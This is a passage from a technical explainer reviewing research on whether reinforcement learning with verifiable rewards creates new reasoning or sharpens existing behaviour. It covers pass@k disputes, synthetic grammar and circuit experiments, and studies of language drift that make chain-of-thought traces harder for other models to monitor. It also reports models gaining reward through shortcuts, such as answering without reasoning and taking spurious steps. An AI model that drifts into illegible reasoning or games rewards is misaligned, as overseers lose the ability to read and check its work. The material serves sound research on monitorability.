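C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong responses. Suppose 2 of 10 responses are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 possible selections, 56 contain only wrong responses, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A shortcut that uses the observed 20% accuracy, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 49% and is too low on average. The researcher then averages pass@k over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures the share of problems the model can solve at least once in 256 attempts.

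The same formula works for any behaviour if c is the number of responses that show it. A behaviour that appears in 1 in 2,000 of the base model's responses has about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 samples. By the rule of three from the previous section, it takes about 6,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

Pass@k for correct answers can't replace this count because it doesn't measure changes in format. If the base model solves a problem in plain prose and the trained model solves it in shorthand, pass@k counts the problem as solved for both.

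### The dispute of 2025

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by RLVR with their base models, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. For mathematics, the base models were pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model used the same prompts and sampling temperature. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples.

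In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, accuracy on a single attempt nearly tripled, but the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Part of the single-attempt gain may have little to do with reasoning, because the pretrained models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses (discussed further in "Finding out whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour"). On AIME 2024, a pretrained Qwen model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

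With so many attempts, a model can also reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read each model's successful responses to problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the easier GSM8K benchmark, the pretrained model had 25 such problems and wrote at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, it did so for 5 out of 6, with a seventh case unclear. The trained model's figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and 4 of 6, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the pretrained model's advantage.

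Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. The second claim goes further than the first. It rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is for a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token))

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds the tokens in a response, on average, given the tokens before each one. For two AIME problems, researchers drew 16 responses from each version of the model. The trained model's responses had as low a perplexity under the pretrained model as the pretrained model's own most typical responses. But a new idea may depend on a single token, which has little effect on the average. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the decisive one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by less than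 1%. The test could therefore easily miss a new strategy written in familiar words.

Liu, Diao and colleagues took the opposite position in ProRL (2025), short for "prolonged reinforcement learning". They trained a model for much longer than usual and took measures to keep its responses varied. According to Wu and colleagues in *The Invisible Leash*, the ProRL team argued that the pattern Yue and colleagues found is limited to specialised domains in which the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly extend a model's reasoning elsewhere.

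Wu and colleagues tested the released ProRL models against their base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 samples per question on some tasks. The second ProRL version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. Even two sets of samples from the same model would differ on some questions, because a very rare success is easy to miss, but chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

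The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL version solved 96% of the questions on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% on a single attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the base model 40%. These results support ProRL's claim on a few tasks, but not a general expansion of what the model can solve.

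This base model had already gone through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it had learned by imitation from a model trained with reinforcement learning. If it already produces a strange format, ProRL didn't create that format, but DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning may have. Comparing it with the model before SFT could show whether SFT introduced the format.

At NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues put the claim more cautiously, saying that current RLVR "rarely" expands the boundary of a model's reasoning. They added a preliminary check in which the result also held for Magistral-medium, a much stronger model trained purely by RLVR. They also cited a newer study as a possible way past the limit.

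### When pass@128 rises

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided the problem of unknown pretraining data by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on synthetic arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from different ranges of difficulty and counted a response as correct only if every step and the answer were right.

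Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on problems with 2 to 10 operations raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on those problems. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the model's ability. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", meaning the model fails on most attempts but not all.

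This explains much of the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested mainly on mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, whereas ProRL's lasting gains were on unusual puzzles. It doesn't settle how large models behave, since a model with 100 million parameters trained only on arithmetic is a very simplified substitute for them.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of reasoning formats. The team put the same arithmetic into a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how often that setting appeared in pretraining, always in its simplest two-operation form. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on both settings equally. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve harder problems in it. At 1%, it learned to solve even problems with 20 operations. A small amount of pretraining data may therefore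 determine what reinforcement learning can develop, and a researcher could easily overlook shorthand that made up 1% of a pretraining set.

Later work on ordinary mathematics is consistent with this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Standard RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while a three-round curriculum raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Each round began with SFT on a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of the trained model's ability, followed by GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. But the teacher's solutions put new reasoning into the model directly, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

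### A grammar in which every step can be checked

Pass@k measures whether a model solved a problem, but not whether it used a new method. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) introduces an artificial task in which a program can classify every step. The task uses an alphabet of 20 letters and a set of rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. In one version, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd* and *s* can become *iq*. Applying a rule forwards is an expansion, and applying it backwards is a contraction. No two rules produce the same string, so each contraction has only one possible result.

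The researchers pretrained a small 12-layer model from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, with each step using a single rule. They then gave it words such as *ndiq* and trained it to contract each word to the letter it had come from. One solution is *ndiq* → *qiq* → *qs* → *a*. The reward was 1 if the response had the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on whether the steps in between followed the grammar.

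The model had only 256 tokens for its response and had to write out the whole word before and after each step. At level 1, a solution with one rule per step fits within the limit. At level 2, even the shortest such solution is one step too long, and each further level up to 5 adds another step. The model therefore has to find a shortcut above level 1. Training used only levels 1 to 3, so levels 4 and 5 are out of distribution in length.

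Every contraction in a response belongs to one of four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Applies one rule backwards | *ndiq* → *qiq* |
| Macro | Combines several successive contractions in one step | *qiq* → *a*, skipping *qs* |
| Parallel | Makes independent contractions at the same time | *ndiq* → *qs* |
| Spurious | Does not follow from the rules | *qi* → *a* |

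The team tested the pretrained model on 16 problems from each level, with 1,024 samples per problem. It solved 10 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 samples.

In the early successes, nearly all contractions were primitive. Macros began to increase at around step 5,000 of training and overtook primitive contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions became common after that. New macros appeared most often at around step 10,000. By the end, most of the macros in the model's responses were ones it had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it no longer relied on a new lucky guess each time. The training curves are averages over three seeds.

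Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data. At each step of a pretraining chain, a parameter ρ multiplied the weight of every available contraction. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4. When ρ was low, macros and parallel contractions never became established during reinforcement learning. At higher values of ρ, they appeared earlier and became more common.

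A higher ρ makes contractions both more frequent and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the team pretrained another model on data with about as many contractions as for ρ = 2, but with fewer of them in succession. This model developed few shortcuts and behaved much like the one with ρ = 1. Evidently, the pretraining data had to include enough contractions in a row for reinforcement learning to combine them into one step.

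### How GRPO filters steps that rejection fine-tuning copies

The study compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model generates responses, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Both methods used the same prompts and four responses per prompt. RFT improved faster at first but levelled off, and GRPO overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. Both methods produced plenty of shortcuts, but many more of RFT's were spurious.

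Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by the way GRPO uses failures. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt are correct, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, occurs in k⁺ of the correct responses and k⁻ of the wrong ones. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage of a correct response is √((G − n)/n) and that of a wrong one is −√(n/(G − n)). Adding up the advantages of all the responses with the feature gives

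√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The first factor is positive, so GRPO reinforces the feature if it appears in a larger fraction of the successes than of the failures, that is, if k⁺/n > k⁻/(G − n).

For example, suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. A spurious step occurs in 3 of the 4 correct responses and 10 of the 12 wrong ones, so its total is √48 × (0.75 − 0.83) ≈ −0.58. A valid macro occurs in 2 correct responses and 1 wrong one, so its total is √48 × (0.50 − 0.08) ≈ +2.89. GRPO therefore makes the spurious step less likely and the macro more likely. RFT trains only on the four correct responses, of which three contain the spurious step and two contain the macro.

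This contrast is less sharp than it looks. The spurious step occurred in 13 of the 16 responses (81%), so imitating the successful responses, 75% of which contain it, should also make it slightly rarer. In general, a feature is more common among the successes than among all responses exactly when it is more common among the successes than among the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT changes the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the reward.

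The difference must therefore come from using few samples over many updates. If one of four responses is correct and all four contain the spurious step, GRPO gives that step no net reinforcement, while RFT trains on the whole correct response, including that step. This is a plausible reason for RFT's spurious steps, and a GRPO run that left out the incorrect responses would test it directly.

GRPO filters solutions by success rather than validity, so it can also spread a bad habit. In an experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single hard geometry problem that the model sometimes answered correctly without any reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. In the grammar task, an invalid step probably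 tends to spoil the rest of the solution, which makes it easier for GRPO to filter out.

### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

In the grammar, a macro is a fixed string of letters, so the model could have memorised a list of useful replacements. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying Boolean circuits. These are chains of logical operations such as AND, OR and XOR (which is true when its two inputs differ).

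The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens. They used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts they later analysed. This checkpoint is the base model for the comparison. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers within 128 tokens.

Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that needed no shortcut, but it rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four over-budget levels, with 16 samples each. A program checked every step and found no invalid steps in the successful solutions. Every successful over-budget solution used at least one macro.

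The team then checked whether the model applied each macro correctly wherever it could on the test circuits. In the table, X and Y stand for any expression:

| Simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

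Variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorised strings can't explain the first two rows. The third simplification was neither demonstrated in SFT nor required during GRPO, yet the model usually applied it correctly. It is closely related to the first two, because in all three the expression in brackets is always true or always false, so the model can remove it. The fourth works differently, and the model never used it. The new skill therefore carried over to a similar simplification but not to a different kind.

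The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 40% to 97% for 7 out of 9 and about 3% to 24% for 4 out of 40. The circuit results are not averaged over several seeds, as the grammar curves are, so the model might learn different macros in another run. Qwen3-4B will also have seen Boolean algebra in pretraining. Hiding the names of the operations makes that knowledge harder to use, but the model may recover some of it after learning what the tokens mean. The fine-tuned model used none of the undemonstrated simplifications, which is evidence that it wasn't already in the habit of using them, but it may still have had a latent tendency to.

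### The difference between "never sampled" and "impossible"

Abdulsalam and colleagues say their results challenge the view that reinforcement learning only makes complete solutions more frequent. The zeros at levels 4 and 5 support their claim, but they come from 32 problems, and the pretrained model could have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on any one problem and still plausibly fail in all 1,024 samples (again by the rule of three). The pretrained model therefore doesn't solve these problems in practice, but it may still be able to.

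At the middle levels, the pretrained model solved three problems at level 2 and one at level 3, where a solution made up only of primitive steps doesn't fit within the token limit. If that limit also applied here, those responses must have contained some kind of shortcut, valid or not. So non-primitive steps were probably not entirely new, even though the pretraining data contained none.

A model may almost never produce a solution even if it can produce each of the solution's parts. Suppose a hard problem needs three macros, and the base model produces each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. It will produce all three about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 samples would include a solution only 0.1% of the time. It would solve an easier problem that needs just one of the macros about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough for GRPO to reinforce the solution.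 If training on easier problems raises the probability of each macro to 50%, the model will solve the hard problem on 12.5% of attempts, and pass@16 will be 88%. Training would then have produced a practically new solution just by making existing steps more frequent.

Whether a behaviour was "already there" therefore depends on whether the researcher looks for the whole behaviour or its parts. For the shorthand on legal questions, the researcher should count single arrows, sentences without verbs and undefined abbreviations in the base model's responses, as well as full pages of shorthand. If the parts are common and only the full pages are missing, training probably assembled the format from patterns the model already produced. Saved checkpoints can show whether the parts became more frequent before the full pages appeared, as primitive contractions did in the grammar.

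The grammar and the circuits were also designed so that only a compressed solution fits within the token limit. Ordinary RLVR usually allows thousands of tokens, so there may be much less pressure to compress. The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce valid compressed steps that the base model hardly ever writes, but not how often this happens when a company trains a large model on mathematics and code.

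### New features inside the model

A model's activations provide a different kind of evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the words that activate it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used a variant that also accounts for the order of the text, training it on one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after reinforcement learning and then applying it unchanged to 29 checkpoints from the training run.

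The paper scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it responded to words associated with reasoning, compared with other words. Thirteen features scored near zero at the early checkpoints and clearly above zero at the end. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is", another to headings that divide a solution into parts, and a third to "we can write" before a new equation. The paper concludes that RLVR built these reasoning behaviours from scratch.

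That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The first checkpoint came from step 2 of training, so the comparison doesn't include the base model. The autoencoder was fitted to the final model and may describe earlier versions less well. It has 24,576 features, so a search for those that rise during training might turn up 13 by chance. The evidence also comes from only one model. The phrases are ordinary mathematical English. If each checkpoint was run on its own responses, a feature could have been inactive early on because the model had not yet started to write the phrase that activates it.

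Two other studies of features point towards sharpening. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base, SFT and reinforcement-learning versions of two Qwen models in a shared set of features. SFT produced many features strongly specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of features that the models had in common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that training strengthened features for formatting and weakened those for content, and interprets the change as drawing out existing abilities. In one model, training suppressed some features that responded to stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, so reinforcement learning can also remove an oddity that the base model already had.

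None of this rules out the possibility that training added a few new features to many existing ones. A direct test would be to give the base model the trained model's finished responses and check whether the 13 features activate. If they do, the base model could already represent these patterns, and training mainly taught it to write them.

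## Finding out whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour

In the running example, a model writes shorthand in 1% of its responses to legal questions after RLVR on maths problems. If its base model never does so on the same questions, the shorthand arose during training, but the reward for correct answers may not have caused it. Any kind of training on maths problems, or repeated training on the model's own text, might have had the same effect. To separate these causes, a researcher has to train the same base model again with one thing changed.

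### The comparison runs

All the runs should start from one checkpoint and use the same prompts, with several seeds each. Besides the RLVR run itself, four controls are useful:

| Control run | What the model learns from | What follows if the shorthand appears here too |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward | Its own responses, rewarded by coin toss | The reward need not carry any information about correctness |
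| SFT on human solutions | Worked solutions written by people | Training on these problems is enough |
| Rejection fine-tuning | Its own correct responses | Imitating its own successes is enough |
| SFT on the RLVR model's responses | Responses from the finished RLVR model | Imitation can pass the shorthand on, whatever first produced it |

A comparison of RLVR with SFT on human solutions changes two things at once, because under RLVR the model learns from its own responses and from wrong responses as well as correct ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated the two in a study of forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during new training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods. GRPO and a form of rejection fine-tuning used the model's own responses, while SFT and SimPO used responses from outside. Only GRPO and SimPO used wrong responses.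 The model forgot less when it learned from its own responses, and the wrong responses made little difference. A model trained by SFT on data from an RL-trained model also forgot as little as one trained by reinforcement learning. The same design would show whether shorthand depends on the model learning from its own text.

Training with random rewards can change a model a great deal. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One of the competing explanations is that a detail of the update rule amplified the model's existing preference for code-style reasoning. If so, a reasoning format can become more common even when the reward does not depend on the answer.

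This control needs many seeds. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model, 16 times on the same kind of fixed responses with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points, but one run reached 80%.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) used SFT to train a model to reason in different languages and to refuse one set of questions when it reasoned in Chinese. It then applied reinforcement learning to a different set of questions and rewarded only the final answer. The model increasingly reasoned in Chinese, and its performance on the first set fell because it refused those questions. This is good evidence that rewarding answers can make a model use an existing reasoning format more often, including on prompts outside the reinforcement learning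 set. Because SFT had already taught the model this format, the experiment doesn't show that such a reward can create one.

### Checkpoints matched on accuracy

An accurate model may write differently from an inaccurate one because it makes fewer false starts. Suppose the RLVR model solves 60% of the maths problems and uses shorthand in 8% of its responses, while the finished SFT model solves 75% and uses shorthand in 2%. If an earlier SFT checkpoint that also solved 60% used shorthand in 7%, most of the difference would have come from accuracy rather than the training method.

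Researchers can match checkpoints by saving many of them during each run and comparing those with the closest scores. Shenfeld and colleagues did this more thoroughly. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results of each training method at every level of accuracy, so their conclusion doesn't depend on a single pair of checkpoints.

Two models with equal accuracy can gain very different amounts from the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other 55%. Researchers should therefore report how long each matched checkpoint trained and how long its responses are, as well as its accuracy.

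### Measuring throughout the run

The Tina-Open-RS1 run, mentioned earlier as evidence about language mixing, shows what a series of checkpoints can add. The base model was a small Qwen model that had gone through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Li and colleagues gave each checkpoint English problems from MATH500:

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
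|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

The mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones up to step 800 but slightly lower at step 1,200. Mixing still went on to reach 100%. The percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that Li and colleagues used 64 responses per checkpoint. If so, only nine responses at step 1,200 were in one language, too few to show that the advantage had really reversed. The scores could explain the early rise in mixing, but without a control run, we don't know whether mixing would also have risen under SFT or random rewards.

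Repeated measurements during training can also reveal a habit that spreads beyond the cases where it helped. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a model learned to write code with many helper functions, which was associated with high rewards at steps 3 to 5. At step 6, the model used this style so freely that the function name it had declared no longer matched any function in the code. A separate count of mismatched names revealed the problem, which was barely visible in the total reward.

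The structure of reasoning can also be measured this way. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), small models wrote their reasoning about puzzles as explicit sequences of moves, which a program could turn into a search tree at every stage of training. The trees became wider but not much deeper. Shorthand could be measured similarly by counting abbreviations, missing verbs and skipped steps separately at each checkpoint.

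Commercial models usually go through several stages of training, so the researcher should save a checkpoint before and after each one. OpenAI could use such checkpoints to test Schoen's suspicion that later safety training, rather than reinforcement learning on answers, made o3's traces hard to read.

### Thirty runs on school maths

Sullivan and Koller combined most of these precautions in their October 2026 study of language drift. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. If a model can solve a task by sharpening what it already does, its language should stay much the same. If the task is new to the model, it has to find new behaviour, and it may also start using new language because the reward doesn't constrain the wording.

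Sullivan and Koller used three pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the school word problems of GSM8K. These models are weak enough that easy problems could stand in for a difficult new task. After searching for the best settings for each model and method, they trained every model five times with SFT on worked solutions and five times with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, making 30 runs. From each run they took the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 128 held-out problems.

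SFT gave higher accuracy than RLVR for Llama and Gemma, but lower accuracy for Qwen. To match the accuracies, the team took a second checkpoint from each run of the more accurate method, choosing the one whose score was closest to that of the other method's run with the same seed. The matches are approximate because, with 128 problems, an accuracy of 23% has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
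|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, first answer correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model, last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside models, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, matched on accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to models from other seeds, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
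| The same, matched on accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The legibility figures are areas under a curve (explained below), not percentage points. A negative figure means the SFT traces were easier to follow.

The two rows for the base model come from a check on sharpening. After answering, the base model invents another question, answers it, and continues this way until it reaches the 256-token limit. The automatic scoring used only the last answer, so it often marked a correct first answer as wrong. Sullivan and Koller counted the two cases separately, without overlap.

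Qwen had the right answer in one position or the other on 61% of the problems. RLVR raised its score by 59 points, from 20% to 79%, and 41 of those points, about two thirds, could come from learning to stop. Llama's combined accuracy rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma's from 3% to 12%, so stopping can explain only a small part of their gains. (The paper describes both increases as nearly threefold, but Gemma's is fourfold on these figures.) Llama and Gemma are also the two models whose RLVR traces were less legible than their SFT traces, as the hypothesis predicts.

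Sullivan and Koller overstate the gains in Llama and Gemma when they call them "a clear indicator of novel behavior discovery". In the experiment by Yue and colleagues described in the previous section, accuracy on a single attempt also nearly tripled, although the base model could already solve most of the problems within 256 attempts. Before training, Llama and Gemma might likewise have been able to solve many of the GSM8K problems occasionally. Measuring pass@k for the base models would show whether they could already solve these problems.

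The hypothesis also rests on a comparison of three models, only one of which, Qwen, could rely on sharpening. Qwen differs from the other two in many other ways, including its pretraining data. A better test would train one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task. Sullivan and Koller say they found only one dataset that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages more on harder questions, which offers some indirect support for the hypothesis, but a hard question may still be of a familiar type.

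### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller had other models guess where a trace was heading:

1. The trained model writes a trace and an answer.
2. The researchers cut the trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length.
3. Three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families read each part, without the question, and guess the answer.
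4. A guess counts as right if it matches the trained model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.
5. The researchers plot the share of right guesses against the portion shown, subtract the SFT curve from the RLVR curve, and calculate the area under the difference.

The empty trace is a control because it gives readers no information. Leaving out the question prevents readers from solving the problem themselves, but it also lowers the score of a trace that relies on the question for its facts. For example, "So 12 are left to share" is clear only to someone who knows how many people are sharing. The score therefore depends partly on how much of the question a trace repeats.

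Legibility also depends on whether the arithmetic is correct. In one of the published examples, Llama after RLVR needs to subtract 2 from 25 and writes "2 - 25 = 23". A reader that calculates correctly will not predict 23. The less accurate method will usually produce more such errors, which is a good reason to match checkpoints on accuracy. For Llama and Gemma, the difference in legibility remained after matching.

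Traces can also differ in length and in how early they reveal the answer. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much these differences affect a similar score in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, the revised version of their study of transfer to weaker models. Their ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.73 with a ranking adjusted for length, and at 0.84 on average with one that used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared. The choice of weak model mattered little, since the rankings from the two they used correlated at 0.90. These checks are reassuring, but a score that ranks very different models well may still be biased when used to compare two versions of one small model.

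A more serious gap is that Sullivan and Koller did not measure how legible the base models' traces were. The SFT traces may have been easier to follow because training on clear human solutions improved them, while RLVR left the wording roughly unchanged. The readers were instruction-tuned models that may well have seen many solutions in the GSM8K style, which would also favour the SFT traces. The results show that RLVR produced less legible traces than SFT for two models, but not that RLVR made either model's language worse.

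This alternative is more plausible given what Shenfeld and colleagues report: reinforcement learning reaches a given accuracy while changing the base model much less than SFT does, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. Sullivan and Koller cite this result and argue that it applies when sharpening is enough. But even on an unfamiliar task, a model trained with reinforcement learning could stay close to its base and still be harder to read than one that SFT has moved towards textbook solutions.

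The drift in the published examples is mild. Llama's RLVR traces often repeat stiff phrases such as "The number of…". In a problem where grooming a dog costs $100, one trace gives $100 as the cost of the dog. The sentence is easy to read but misdescribes the quantity, and the final answer is correct. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a shift in meaning and acknowledge that none of their models' traces were as illegible as some frontier traces. A control model trained with SFT on the RLVR models' own traces would show whether these habits require reinforcement learning or can be learned just as easily by imitation.

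### Whether each run drifts in its own direction

Sullivan and Koller repeated the guessing test, this time giving the traces from one RLVR run to the four other RLVR runs of the same model, and the SFT traces to the other SFT runs. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR runs scored lower on each other's traces than the SFT runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each RLVR run developed its own unusual language, and warn that even a model trained on the same data may not reliably monitor another's reasoning.

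The comparison doesn't quite establish this. All five SFT runs imitated the same solutions, so they were bound to write similarly. The RLVR traces of Llama and Gemma were also harder for outside models to follow, so they would be harder for the other runs too. The difference between RLVR and SFT was smaller with readers from other seeds than with outside readers (−0.17 against −0.24 for Llama and −0.09 against −0.17 for Gemma). This could mean that the RLVR runs shared some habits, but the SFT traces also had different readers, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

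A researcher could test whether the runs changed in separate directions by having each run read its own traces and those of the other four. If each run has its own dialect, it should predict its own answers clearly better than the other runs do, and by a wider margin than under SFT. Scores for individual seeds would also allow a permutation test of the main result, which would give a p-value of 2/252, or about 0.008, if all five RLVR runs were less legible than all five SFT runs.

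Training runs that start from the same model can diverge. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models had very different personas, and some wrote strings of hyphenated words. But Zhong, who calls this a toy project, let each model choose its own reward, so the runs differed in what training rewarded. Under RLVR, every run has the same reward, which leaves fewer ways to diverge.

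### Three theorems about language drift

Sullivan and Koller also give a mathematical account of why RLVR might lead to drift. Let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person who receives prompt x writes trace z and answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the same probability for the model. They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts:

LD(π) = E_x [ Σ P(z, y | x) × ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) ) ]

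The sum covers every possible trace and answer. Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it becomes large if the model almost never writes something that people often write. Nobody can calculate P, so the definition is useful only in the proofs. The proofs assume that texts have a limited length and that people and models give every possible text a probability above zero.

Let R(π) be the model's expected reward, meaning its average probability of giving the correct answer. The theorems are as follows:

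| Theorem | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sup LD(π_n) = ∞, over all sequences of checkpoints π_0, …, π_n in which R never falls | Training that only has to keep or raise the reward sets no limit on drift |
| 2 | sup LD(π_n) ≤ γ < ∞, over all sequences in which the cross-entropy with the SFT data never rises | Training that has to keep or improve its fit to fixed examples does set a limit |
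| 3 | For every ε ≥ 0 there is a δ > ε such that max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε | Whatever the limit on drift, a looser one allows a higher reward |

Here sup means the smallest upper limit, and cross-entropy measures how improbable the model finds the training examples.

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a model that answers every question correctly but always writes the trace people are least likely to write. Mixing a growing share of this model into the base model never lowers the reward, but it shrinks the probability of every other trace towards zero, and drift grows without limit. Theorem 2 holds because in SFT, a model that gave almost no probability to the example solutions would fit them badly.

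Theorem 3 holds because the best possible model never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so this model assigns zero probability to some texts that people write, which makes its drift infinite. Any model with limited drift therefore earns less than the highest reward. Mixing in a little of the best possible model would raise its reward and push its drift past the limit.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drift can't be constrained without constraining reward, and suggest that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning to make models more capable.

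### What the theorems leave open

The conclusion about readable reasoning depends on LD measuring readability, which it does poorly. Suppose people explain a certain problem in 100 equally common ways, all of them clear. A model that uses one of these explanations 99.01% of the time and each of the others 0.01% of the time is always readable and has a drift of about 4.5. A second model that writes gibberish 99% of the time, and otherwise writes exactly as people do, has almost the same drift, about ln 100, or 4.6.

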